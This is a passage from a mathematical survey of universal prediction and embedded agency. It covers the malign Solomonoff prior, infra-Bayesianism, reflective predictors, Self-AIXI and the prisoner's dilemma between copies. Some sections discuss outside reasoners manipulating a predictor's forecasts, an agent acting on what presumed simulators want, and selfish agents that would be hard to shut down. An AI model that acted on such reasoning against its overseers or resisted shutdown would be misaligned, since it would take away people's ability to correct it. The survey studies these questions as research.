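| The same, if a program prints the sequence in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Errors on such a sequence | Order of $\log n$ | Order of $\log n$ |
| Extra loss on random data from a polynomial-time source | Open | At most of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$ |

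Neither prior is computable in polynomial time on all strings. If one were, Putnam's construction would produce a polynomial-time sequence on which that prior always fails, which would contradict the bound on errors.

It is unclear whether a speed prior defeats Christiano's argument. The reasoners would have to evolve, learn their physics and simulate other worlds before sending anything, and Xu thinks this delay might let other programs outweigh theirs. But a universe with very fast reasoners could still receive more weight. Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that fast programs may contain slow ones. A program might search for a good predictor and then run it. Finding an efficient predictor can take longer than finding an inefficient one, so the fastest program overall may use the inefficient one, which has computing time to spare for other goals.

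Xu also considers making the choice of machine depend on precise details of our history. Reasoners elsewhere would then need a lot of computation to predict which prior we would use, and would lose the advantage of concentrating on it. This assumes that they can't simulate our history with little computation and don't coordinate with reasoners in other universes.

### Programs that a predictor cannot run

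A real predictor can't run any of these universes, so it has to estimate their outputs under logical uncertainty. People disagree about whether this helps. A commenter on Wyeth's post notes that any robot would have to use an approximation of Solomonoff induction, and that the argument may or may not apply to the approximation. Xu also suggests that the problem might not matter in practice because the prior is hard to compute.

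A review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues instead, informally and without a proof, that a sufficiently capable reasoner doesn't need to simulate other universes in detail. The reasoner could estimate which kinds of simple universes produce civilizations and what those civilizations tend to want. It might then conclude that it is probably in a simulation, and act on its estimate of what the simulators want. On this view, the danger affects any powerful agent that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations, including agents that use speed priors. The reviewer adds that it would be unsafe to rely on an agent being too weak for such reasoning.

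Another commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind, and suggested that an AI should refuse to act when its motives conflict. The reviewer answered that an AI which stops at every small conflict would never act. Allowing some margin wouldn't help either, because the simulation hypothesis might explain enough additional bits of the agent's observations to exceed any reasonable margin.

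Logical induction doesn't resolve whether manipulative reasoners could mislead an agent. In the limit, a logical inductor's prices dominate the universal prior, so a program that contains such reasoners keeps at least a fixed fraction of its weight in that prior. On any finite day, the price of a forecast depends on traders' guesses about programs that are still running, and no theorem establishes whether those guesses would favour the honest program. The logical induction criterion also permits wrong prices on any finite number of days, so a single manipulated forecast would not violate it.

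## 2017 to 2026: prediction when no hypothesis is fully right

The bound on prediction error assumes realizability, meaning that one of the predictor's hypotheses is exactly right. An agent that is part of its world should usually expect this assumption to fail, unless it has a reflective oracle. This is because a predictor that mixes hypotheses needs more computing time than any one of them, and a complete prediction of the world would have to include the predictor's own behavior.

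When no hypothesis is fully right, Bayes' rule can behave badly even in simple cases. Suppose an agent predicts flips of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/4 or that it is 3/4. Each heads triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and each tails divides them by 3. As the flips continue, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails and eventually exceeds any given size in both directions, so the agent's forecasts swing between almost 1/4 and almost 3/4 forever.

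A hypothesis can also lose its weight because of a mistake unrelated to what it gets right. Suppose each even-numbered bit in a sequence copies the bit before it. One hypothesis predicts the copying with certainty but gives every odd bit a probability of 0.9 of being 1. The only other hypothesis is a fair coin. If the odd bits are all 0, the copying hypothesis gives each pair of bits a probability of 0.1, and the coin gives it 0.25. After 10 pairs, the odds are about 9,500 to 1 in favour of the coin. The mixture then gives each even bit a probability of about one half, although the copying hypothesis has predicted all of them perfectly.

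The mixture's total logarithmic loss is still within a constant of its best hypothesis's loss. But here the best hypothesis is the coin, which does not help predict the even bits.

### Incomplete models

Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) allows hypotheses that leave some things unspecified. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. A set is convex if every weighted average of two members is also a member. Each member assigns ordinary probabilities to observations, but the model does not specify how likely each member is to be the true distribution. Economists call this lack of probabilities Knightian uncertainty.

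The incomplete model for the copying rule contains every distribution under which the even bits copy the odd ones with probability 1. A model can also restrict probabilities without fixing them. Suppose a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, and 30% of the time it replaces the true reading with a random one. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever process produces the true readings. The set of all distributions with this property is an incomplete model of the sensor. A source can satisfy many incomplete models.

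Kosoy's theorem concerns any list of incomplete models, finite or infinite. It establishes that there is a forecaster $F$ such that, for every model $M$ on the list and every source in $M$, with probability one,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d_n\big(F(x_{1:n}),\,M(x_{1:n})\big)=0 .$$

Here $F(x_{1:n})$ is the forecast for the whole future after $n$ observations, and $M(x_{1:n})$ is the set of distributions that $M$ still permits. The distance $d_n$ compares the forecast with the nearest permitted distribution. It measures how much the two can differ in the expected value of any quantity that depends smoothly on the observations, with the most weight on observations soon after the $n$-th. In the copying example, the forecast probability that a pair will match tends to 1, both for the next pair and for a pair any fixed number of steps ahead. This holds even if an adversary sees the forecast before choosing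 the other bits.

The proof adapts the market from logical induction. Suppose every member of $M$ gives the next bit a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 of being 1, but the forecast is 0.5. A gambler can buy a share in "the next bit is 1" for 0.50 and gain at least 0.10 on average, whichever member of $M$ is true. By a theorem about convex sets, such a bet exists whenever the forecast lies outside $M$. If $M$ were not convex, there might be no such bet. For example, if the only permitted probabilities were 0.2 and 0.8, no bet at a price of 0.50 would be profitable under both. As in logical induction, a fixed-point theorem yields forecasts that limit every gambler's total profit, so the forecasts must approach $M$.

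The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy leaves computing costs out of the analysis. The convergence is also weaker than a Bayesian's under realizability, where forecasts for all events, however distant, become uniformly accurate.

If only the next observation matters, a rule that applies only at some times is what researchers in online learning call a sleeping expert, a forecaster that may decline to predict. An earlier forum post on logical uncertainty, *Subsequence induction draft*, had already used the idea. It describes an algorithm that competes with every fast program on whatever questions the program chooses to answer. On those questions, the product of the algorithm's probabilities for the correct answers stays above a fixed fraction of the program's product. This guarantee is much stronger than passing the generalized Benford test.

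### Choosing by the worst case

An agent also needs to choose actions. Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, extended incomplete models to agents. A hypothesis becomes a set $B$ of environments, and the agent picks the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in B}\;V_\nu^{\pi}.$$

If the true environment is in $B$, the agent can expect at least this much. The guarantee weakens as $B$ grows. If $B$ contained every environment, every policy would have the same worst case, so the rule would give no guidance. Wyeth and Hutter use the same cautious rule when they treat lost probability as ignorance.

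The hard part is updating on observations. In Appel and Kosoy's example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments. COPY pays 1 if the agent names the side that came up, and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails. When the coin shows heads, it pays 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The expected rewards are:

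| What the agent says | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The opposite side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to always say "tails". If the coin shows heads, saying "heads" gives a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so an agent that considers only what is still possible has no reason to stick to its plan.

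Appel and Kosoy's update also counts the expected reward from the outcomes that did not happen. If the agent would have said "tails" after tails, that branch contributes 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" now gives totals of $0.5+0.5=1$ and $0.25+0=0.25$, while saying "tails" gives $0.5+0=0.5$ and $0.25+0.5=0.75$. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the flip, so the agent says "tails". In general, the agent stores an unscaled measure $m$ and a number $b$ for each possibility, and evaluates a plan with utility $u$ by $m(u)+b$. The measure reflects how probable the observations were under that possibility, and $b$ is the expected reward from the branches that did not happen.

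This gives the agent the consistency of updateless decision theory without making it return to an original prior, which logical inductors lack.

The agent in this example can't choose at random. If it could say "heads" a quarter of the time after heads, and "tails" otherwise, it would guarantee itself 0.625. Appel and Kosoy consider only deterministic policies, partly because an agent inside its world can't assume it has a source of random bits that nothing else can read or influence.

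They also handle environments that respond to predictions of the agent. Suppose a predictor puts 100 dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a visible dollar behind. We can list one environment for each prediction and add a fictitious rule that the agent receives an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong, so that a wrong prediction is never the worst case. Leaving the dollar then has a worst case of 100, and taking it has a worst case of 1. The agent chooses the action with the better worst case, so it leaves the dollar. A repaired version of this trick with infinite rewards covers every problem of this type, while a mathematically neater version with finite rewards covers fewer.

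### Physics and computation in one hypothesis

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) uses these sets for an agent that has to locate itself in the physical world. Kosoy and Appel object to bridge rules, which translate between physical events and the agent's experiences, because the rules make hypotheses longer and give the observer a special status. If someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, all the pixels turn black. This is a very simple event in the agent's data, so a hypothesis on which the laws of nature change at that moment is only slightly longer than the correct one, even though a covered camera is no reason to doubt physics.

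Each of their hypotheses is a convex set of distributions over pairs $(y,x)$, where $y$ assigns an output to each program in a fixed finite list and $x$ is the state of the physical world. Only one assignment is correct, but the agent hasn't worked out which. A hypothesis can therefore describe how the world would look if a computation came out one way or another.

Suppose that the only program computes whether the googolth digit of pi is odd, and that a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the digit is odd and 0.2 if it is even. The agent has no probability for the digit. The two distributions for the lamp have a common part, 0.2 for "lit" and 0.1 for "unlit", which does not depend on the digit, while the remaining 0.7 does. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability the hypothesis allows for the world not running the program equals the size of this common part, 0.3. If the lamp were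 lit exactly when the digit is odd, there would be no common part, and the world would certainly be running the program.

This result relies on a construction called the bridge transform, which adds to each pair $(y,x)$ a set $\alpha$ of assignments, including $y$, that the physical world does not distinguish. If $\alpha$ contains both "odd" and "even", the world is not running the digit program. Roughly, replacing $y$ with any other member of $\alpha$ must not contradict the original hypothesis. The construction needs Knightian uncertainty about the outputs. With ordinary probabilities instead, it degenerates and implies, more or less, that the world runs every program.

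The list of programs includes the agent's own source code, applied to each possible history of actions and observations. The agent is present wherever the physical world depends on that code's output, so the agent needs no separate bridge rule. The bridge transform may supply what Wei Dai's similar proposal lacked, a way to recognize which physical processes carry out the agent's procedure. When the agent considers a policy, it assumes that its code follows the policy only on histories that the world has computed. This keeps the agent from taking responsibility for copies of itself with false memories. The choice of a prior over worlds remains open.

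Kosoy and Appel prove that such a construction has several properties it should have. It always exists, and leaving out $\alpha$ returns the original hypothesis. A program that certainly runs still certainly runs when the world is described in more detail. Leaving out programs whose outputs follow from those of others makes no difference. The proofs cover finite sets of programs and states, and there is no theorem yet on how fast such an agent learns. Kosoy and Appel call their definition of the agent's alternatives tentative.

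The theory represents logical uncertainty and the agent's place in the world in a single hypothesis, but it handles logical uncertainty much less fully than logical induction does. It does not determine which beliefs about an unfinished computation are reasonable, or how to learn from similar computations that have finished.

### Preferences that the theory excludes

A hypothesis can imply that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because some finer detail of the world might depend on the program's output. Together with worst-case evaluation, this limits what an agent can want. Suppose an agent has only one possible experience, seeing a red room. It assigns a loss of 5 to this experience and a loss of 2 to having no experience. Because it can never rule out the experience, its worst-case loss for having no experience is also 5, so its preference for no experience over the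 red room has no effect.

Kosoy and Appel prove in general that every loss function behaves like one under which running more computations never makes things worse. They call this the monotonicity principle. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself does no harm. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about. People can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing, so the theory seems unable to express some human preferences. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that it would also be hard to get a selfish agent of this kind to shut down.

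They offer four possible replies. The first is that humans may not be perfect physicalists, so a theory of human preferences may need something extra, such as an account of which copy a person expects to be. The second is that the formalism may be wrong, although the obvious fix invalidates the theorem about more detailed descriptions and probably removes the ability to learn. The third is that a person who seems to prefer death to suffering may give some probability to an afterlife. The fourth is to accept the principle and its odd consequences. A year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection and wrote that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange. The replies give reasons why the conflict might be tolerable, but none of them provides a way to represent the excluded preferences.

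### Partial rules in a Bayesian mixture

Infra-Bayesianism gives up the single probability distribution. For prediction, at least, this may not be necessary if the predictor has a reflective oracle. Daniel Chiang and Wyeth (2025), in *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior*, consider a sequence that different experts predict in turn. Let $x^{(i)}$ be the segment on which expert $\mu_i$ is awake. For the reflective predictor $\xi$, whose class contains every hypothesis that a program can compute with the oracle, they prove that

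$$-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;\sum_i\Big(K(\mu_i)-\log_2\mu_i\big(x^{(i)}\mid\text{all earlier bits}\big)\Big)+r+c,$$

where $r$ is the complexity of the list of switching times and $c$ is a constant. If there are three experts of 50 bits each and the switching times take 30 bits to describe, $\xi$ loses at most $180+c$ bits more than the experts do together, however long the segments are. The bound holds on every sequence.

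The proof treats "follow whichever expert is awake" as one more hypothesis, which $\xi$ dominates. Each expert can use all the earlier bits, including those that other experts predicted. Chiang and Wyeth prove a bound for the ordinary universal prior only when the experts are independent of each other. They think, but have not proved, that the ordinary predictor fails to match experts that alternate forever, because of the failure on selected bits that Lattimore and colleagues found. They later learned that MIRI researchers had apparently known of the connection between sleeping experts and reflective predictors.

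A list of experts still has to cover every bit. In a report for the PIBBSS research fellowship, Kusum removes this requirement by using the predictor's own forecasts to fill the gaps. We turn the copying rule into a complete hypothesis by predicting each even bit with the rule and each odd bit with $\xi$'s own forecast. This hypothesis and $\xi$ make identical forecasts on the odd bits, so only the even bits can change the odds between them. The hypothesis belongs to $\xi$'s class because a program with the oracle can compute $\xi$'s forecasts. This argument doesn't work for the ordinary predictor, because its forecasts are harder to compute than its hypotheses.

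### The error bound for intervals

Kusum's theorem covers incomplete models that limit the probability of the next bit being 1 to an interval. For every history $\sigma$, a program computes a lower limit $l(\sigma)$ and an upper limit $u(\sigma)$. The completed hypothesis moves $\xi$'s forecast to the nearest permitted value:

$$\nu(1\mid\sigma)=\max\big\{\,l(\sigma),\;\min\{\xi(1\mid\sigma),\,u(\sigma)\}\big\}.$$

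A forecast that is already in the interval stays as it is. One that is outside moves closer to every probability the model permits, so $\nu$ expects to gain on $\xi$ whichever permitted source is true. Suppose the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\xi$ forecasts 0.5, so that $\nu$ forecasts 0.6. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected gain in logarithmic loss is

$$0.7\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.3\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}\approx 0.061 .$$

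The gain is smallest when the true probability is 0.6, where it is 0.0201. Kusum proves that the gain is always at least $2d^2$, where $d$ is the distance from $\xi$'s forecast to the interval. Here $d$ is 0.1, so this lower bound is 0.02.

Dominance limits the total gain. Let $K(l,u)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes both limits, and let $d_t$ be the distance at the $t$-th bit. For every source that satisfies the model,

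$$2\,\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^{\,2}\Big]\;\le\;\big(K(l,u)+C\big)\ln 2 .$$

The forecasts therefore approach the permitted intervals with probability one. Suppose the description takes 100 bits, including the constant $C$. The right side is then about 69.3. Each forecast that misses its interval by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.02 to the sum on the left, so the expected number of such misses is at most $69.3/0.02$, or about 3,470.

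The ordinary bound gives about the same number for a source of complexity 100 bits, but here the 100 bits describe only the rule. An adversary may choose the rest of the data, which need not follow any computable law.

A similar bound covers events involving the next $m$ bits, such as "at least three of the next ten bits are 1". The bound grows a little faster than $m$. For $m=10$ and the same 100 bits, the expected number of violations is at most about 36,000.

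For a rule that predicts selected bits, we set both the lower and upper limits to the predicted probability where the rule applies. Elsewhere, we set the lower limit to 0 and the upper limit to 1. The theorem then implies that $\xi$ learns every computable rule of this kind. If the even bits copy the odd ones only nine times out of ten, the probability $\xi$ assigns to the next even bit being a copy tends to 0.9. Lattimore and colleagues had left this case open for the rescaled ordinary predictor.

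Kosoy's theorem is more general in one respect, because it allows convex sets that no interval for the next bit can describe. But Kosoy builds a new forecaster for each list of models and gives no rate of convergence. Kusum's result covers a single Bayesian predictor and bounds its total error by the length of the rule.

### Calibration on every sequence

A. P. Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian expects to be calibrated, meaning that the Bayesian's own prior assigns probability one to the forecasts matching the frequencies. If the prior is wrong, they may not match. Kusum proves that $\xi$ is calibrated on every sequence.

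Let $p_t$ be the forecast that the $t$-th bit $x_t$ is 1, and let $w$ be a computable function that gives each forecast a weight between 0 and 1. If the weights along the sequence add up to infinity, then

$$\frac{\sum_{t\le n}w(p_t)\,(x_t-p_t)}{\sum_{t\le n}w(p_t)}\;\longrightarrow\;0 .$$

By choosing weights that are zero except for forecasts close to 0.7, we can check whether about 70% of the corresponding bits are 1.

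The proof again builds a hypothesis out of $\xi$'s own forecasts. Suppose 80% of the bits are 1 when $\xi$ forecasts 0.7. A hypothesis that forecasts 0.742 in these cases and agrees with $\xi$ everywhere else lowers the average logarithmic loss by about 0.0165 nats per bit in these cases. If the hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, including the constant, dominance limits the total reduction to 69.3 nats. A steady mismatch of this size can therefore last for at most about 4,200 such forecasts.

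For logical inductors, the corresponding average error is only guaranteed to come close to 0 infinitely often, though it converges if each selected sentence is settled soon enough. A logical inductor may have to assign probabilities to thousands of sentences before the first is settled. The error of Kusum's predictor always converges because it receives each bit before forecasting the next. Logical inductors have the advantage that their probabilities are computable, while the forecasts of $\xi$ require a reflective oracle and are limit computable at best.

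### The ordinary predictor and other open cases

Kusum also asks whether $\xi$'s forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in its class. Dominance alone does not guarantee this, because for any predictor that gives every string a positive probability, there is another distribution that always stays within a factor of 2 of the predictor but that no algorithm can compute from the predictor's forecasts.

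Kusum gets around this by modifying $\xi$. The new predictor stores every probability $p$ that a hypothesis gives as the forecast $\tfrac13+\tfrac13 p$, from which anyone can recover $p$. Each of these forecasts follows a different history made up of some number of 1s and then a single 0. An infinite sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so at most one forecast changes along it, and the new predictor always gives a string at least a third of the probability that $\xi$ does. Whether the original $\xi$ already has this property is unknown.

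None of these results settles how the ordinary predictor handles rules that involve chance. The hypothesis that uses the predictor's forecasts where the rule makes no prediction is outside the ordinary class, so dominance does not apply to it. A proof for the rescaled predictor would need a different method, and nobody has found a counterexample.

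## 2023 to 2026: agents that predict their own actions

AIXI searches through all its possible future actions, so it never has to predict which of them it will take. Since 2023, researchers have studied agents that do predict their own actions. These predictions can replace part of the search, and an agent can also use them to learn about other agents that resemble it.

### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which keeps two separate mixtures. The mixture $\xi$ covers environments and predicts percepts, and the mixture $\zeta$ covers policies and predicts the agent's own actions. After a history $h$, the agent takes the action $a$ with the highest value

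$$Q(h,a)=\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,V(h\,a\,e)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward in the percept $e$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. $V$ is the discounted reward that the agent expects from then on if $\zeta$ generates its later actions. Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI maximizes only over its present action. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to how people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

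Repeated one-step improvements can add up to long-range planning. The agent's improved choices become part of the history, so $\zeta$ learns to predict them. $V$ then describes an agent that already looks one step ahead, so choosing the best action according to $V$ amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on.

The process can also get stuck. Suppose a task lasts two cycles. Resting pays 0.3 in either cycle. Working pays nothing in the first cycle, but pays 1 in the second if the agent also worked in the first. A planner works twice and gets 1, while resting twice yields 0.6. Self-AIXI has to consider whether it would finish the job. If it expects to do so with probability $q$, starting is worth

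$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot 0.3=0.3+0.7\,q,$$

which is more than 0.6 only if $q$ is above 3/7. An agent with $q=0.3$ values starting at 0.51, so it rests. It would in fact have finished, because in the second cycle 1 is better than 0.3. But since it never starts, it never observes itself finishing.

### When Self-AIXI becomes optimal

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's if the mixture $\xi$ dominates the true environment, $\zeta$ dominates the policy that Self-AIXI follows, and a condition called "sensibly off-policy" holds. This last condition excludes cases like the unfinished job. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) adapts the theorem to its own agents and adds further dominance conditions.

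The off-policy condition concerns the gap between the best value the agent could achieve and the value $V$ it predicts for itself, both according to its own beliefs about the environment. From some time on, the expected gap after the worst possible next action must be at most $1+\alpha$ times the expected gap after the action the agent takes, for some positive $\alpha<1/\gamma-1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first gap can be at most about 11% larger than the second.

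A short calculation shows why this is enough. Let $g_t$ be the expected gap at time $t$. Once the self-model is accurate, choosing the best present action leaves only the discounted gap after the next step, so

$$g_t\;\le\;\gamma\,(1+\alpha)\,g_{t+1}$$

up to an error that vanishes. The factor in front is less than 1. If it is 0.95, for example, applying the inequality 100 times gives a bound of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, because no gap is larger than 1. The gap therefore tends to 0.

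Catt and colleagues did not construct a class of policies for which $\zeta$ provably dominates Self-AIXI's own policy. Two groups, Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues, showed at about the same time that reflective oracles, the randomizing oracles of 2015, provide such a class.

The off-policy condition is harder to meet. Catt and colleagues conjectured that it holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes, except perhaps some exotic ones. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this with a dogmatic prior like that of Leike and Hutter. For some universal machine and some computable environment, Self-AIXI never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though its prior gives positive weight to the truth. The same failure occurs if the agent plans any fixed number of steps ahead instead of one. Wyeth had pointed out the failure in a forum post, without a rigorous proof.

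An agent can avoid the off-policy condition by looking further and further ahead as time passes, but this brings back much of the search that self-prediction was supposed to replace. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that Self-AIXI still has to explore enough to collect correct data about the world.

Kim and Lee (2026) propose a model-free universal agent, which learns how much reward to expect from an action without predicting what the environment will do next.

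### Universes

Self-AIXI updates $\zeta$ only on its actions and $\xi$ only on its percepts. It therefore has a model of itself but does not consider itself part of the world. Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, merge the two mixtures. Their hypotheses are universes. A universe $\lambda$ assigns probabilities to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent's beliefs are a mixture of universes,

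$$\rho(h)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h).$$

Joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter's variant of AIXI, predicts its own actions in the same way as its percepts. It uses the conditional probability $\rho(a\mid h)$ to predict its next action and $\rho(e\mid h,a)$ to predict the percept that follows.

An embedded best response is a policy that maximizes expected reward under $\rho(e\mid h,a)$. The agent conditions on its own action, so the action can change its beliefs about which universe it is in. $\rho$ must give every finite history a positive probability so that the conditional probabilities are defined. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a grain of uncertainty. Adding one universe that produces everything at random is enough to meet it. This prevents the division by zero in the problem of the 5-dollar and 10-dollar bills, but it doesn't ensure sensible beliefs about actions the agent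 never takes.

The agent differs from Self-AIXI only if its prior links policies to environments. Let $w(\pi)$ be the total weight of the universes in which the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $w(\nu)$ the total weight of those with environment $\nu$. For a universe made up of $\pi$ and $\nu$, the degree of functional similarity is

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)} .$$

If $S$ is 0 for every universe, an agent's actions give it no information about its environment. Suppose instead that an agent's policy takes 100 bits to describe and its environment is a second agent with the same policy. Describing the two agents separately takes 200 bits. If the instruction "run the same policy again" takes 10 bits, describing them together takes 110, so $S$ is about 90. This makes the bound on total prediction error about 90 bits lower than for an agent with separate mixtures.

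Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior that weights universes by their program length always links policies to environments, for any universal machine, and that some universes have an arbitrarily high $S$. It is less certain that this improves prediction, because a smaller error bound doesn't guarantee fewer errors, and some priors with a very large $S$ give the same forecasts as the separate mixtures. The linked mixture predicts at least as well on average over all universes when they are weighted by the agent's own prior, but any Bayesian expects their own forecasts to do best by that measure.

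### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Suppose that the agent gives probability $\beta$ to the other player being an exact copy of it. Otherwise, the other player is unrelated and cooperates with probability $c$. The agent has not yet decided, and under either hypothesis it expects to cooperate with probability $c$ itself. Its action therefore doesn't change $\beta$, but does change its forecast of the other player's move:

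$$P(\text{other cooperates}\mid\text{I cooperate})=\beta+(1-\beta)\,c,$$

$$P(\text{other cooperates}\mid\text{I defect})=(1-\beta)\,c .$$

Cooperating is worth twice the upper probability, and defecting is worth 1 plus twice the lower one. Cooperating is therefore worth $2\beta-1$ more than defecting, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy. For $\beta=0.6$ and $c=0.5$, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. A causal decision theorist would use a probability of 0.5 that the other player cooperates, whatever its own choice, so cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 2.

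The agents can also learn that they are alike. In an example by Meulemans and colleagues, two copies play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is, and otherwise treats the other player's policy as an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects for $k$ rounds against a defector. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has to explain one such run of defections and the other hypothesis has to explain two, so

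$$\beta=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

This is above 1/2 when $\alpha>m_k/(1+m_k)$. For example, suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1, that 5% of policies by weight always defect against a defector, and that half of the remaining weight drops out in each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection | $m_k$ | Probability of a copy | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.17 | −0.65 |
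| 2 | 0.288 | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.50 | +0.01 |

Both agents cooperate in the fifth round. They keep cooperating because each further round with identical moves makes a coincidence less likely. If $\alpha$ were below about 0.048, they would defect forever, since $m_k$ never falls below 0.05.

### Equilibria that allow for similarity

Mutual cooperation in a single round is not a Nash equilibrium, so Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria that allow it. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is an embedded best response to that player's own mixture of universes, and each mixture assigns the true probabilities to the actual course of play. The players' beliefs can still be wrong about what would have happened after other moves.

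An embedded equilibrium also restricts those other beliefs, using a publicly known probability distribution $q$ over the universes that the relations between the players allow. The players use the true probabilities for moves that can occur and $q$ for moves that never occur. If $q$ allows only identical moves, a player who considers defecting concludes that the other would defect as well, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If $q$ holds the other players' policies fixed, the definition reduces to that of a Nash equilibrium.

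Meulemans and colleagues consider embedded agents that repeat a known game forever, see each other's moves, and have priors with a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. They prove that for every $\varepsilon>0$, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the agents' beliefs and policies eventually form a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that the beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to $\varepsilon$. If all the agents have the same mixture, their play also comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. Without a shared mixture it may not, because some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces. In Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theory, by contrast, for every subjective equilibrium of a repeated game, some Nash equilibrium produces the same play.

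If the agents must also learn the rewards, then for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. It is enough for the agents to hold dogmatic beliefs about what would happen if they deviated. In this setting, we can therefore infer little about how well the agents do from their convergence to a subjective equilibrium.

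### Objections to using one's action as evidence

Causal decision theorists object that the agent mistakes evidence about the other player's move for influence over it. Its choice can't change what the other player does in the same round, and defecting gives it 1 more in either case. Defenders of the evidential calculation reply that two exact copies always make the same move, so they get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. Copies that reason causally both defect, so they get 1 each.

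The calculation can go wrong when the other player only seems to be a copy. Suppose the agent in the table meets a player who always defects. After four rounds of mutual defection, the agent cooperates and gets 0 instead of 1. The moves now differ, which refutes the copy hypothesis, so the agent defects from then on. In a game played only once, it could not correct its mistake.

Another objection is that the agent does not need evidential reasoning to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary agent that gives weight $\alpha$ to an environment that repeats the agent's move back to it. This agent wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate, but the threshold for $\alpha$ is the same. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that embedded and ordinary agents have the same subjective equilibria once the agents have to learn the environment too. They consider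 a large weight for the repeating environment harder to justify than a large weight for a copy, but this is debatable because a program that repeats its input is very short.

They also argue that a preference for short programs supports a large $\alpha$, because a universe with two identical agents has roughly half the description length of one with two different agents. This compares individual universes, whereas $\alpha$ is the total weight of all universes with copies. There are many more universes with different agents, and their weights add up. If "run the same policy again" takes 10 bits, $\alpha$ is roughly $2^{-10}$, however long the policy is. Rounds of mutual defection can raise the odds of a copy by at most a factor of $1/m_\infty$, where $m_\infty$ is the weight of the policies that always defect against a defector. "Always defect" is a short program, so this factor might be less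 than $2^{10}$. Whether the copies ever cooperate then depends on whether "run the same policy again" or "always defect" is shorter on the chosen universal machine.

Meulemans and colleagues choose evidential decision theory because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and because it fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. Neither reason shows that the evidential choice is the rational one. The researchers leave out functional decision theory because it is hard to formalize in their setting. In that theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

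### The reflective universal inductor

The theorems about equilibria assume a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's prior gives the true universe nonzero probability. If an embedded agent's prior mixes all the ordinary universes, none of them contains the agent, for the same reason that AIXI is outside its own class. The assumption then fails. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem in two ways, with a reflective oracle and with a new oracle of their own.

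The new oracle answers questions about a single predictor $\rho$, called a reflective universal inductor. Given a bit $b$, a history $h$ and a fraction $p$, the oracle reports whether $\rho(b\mid h)$ is above $p$. The predictor is a mixture of all programs of a certain kind, and those programs may consult the oracle. Like a reflective oracle, the new oracle may answer at random only when $\rho(b\mid h)$ equals $p$.

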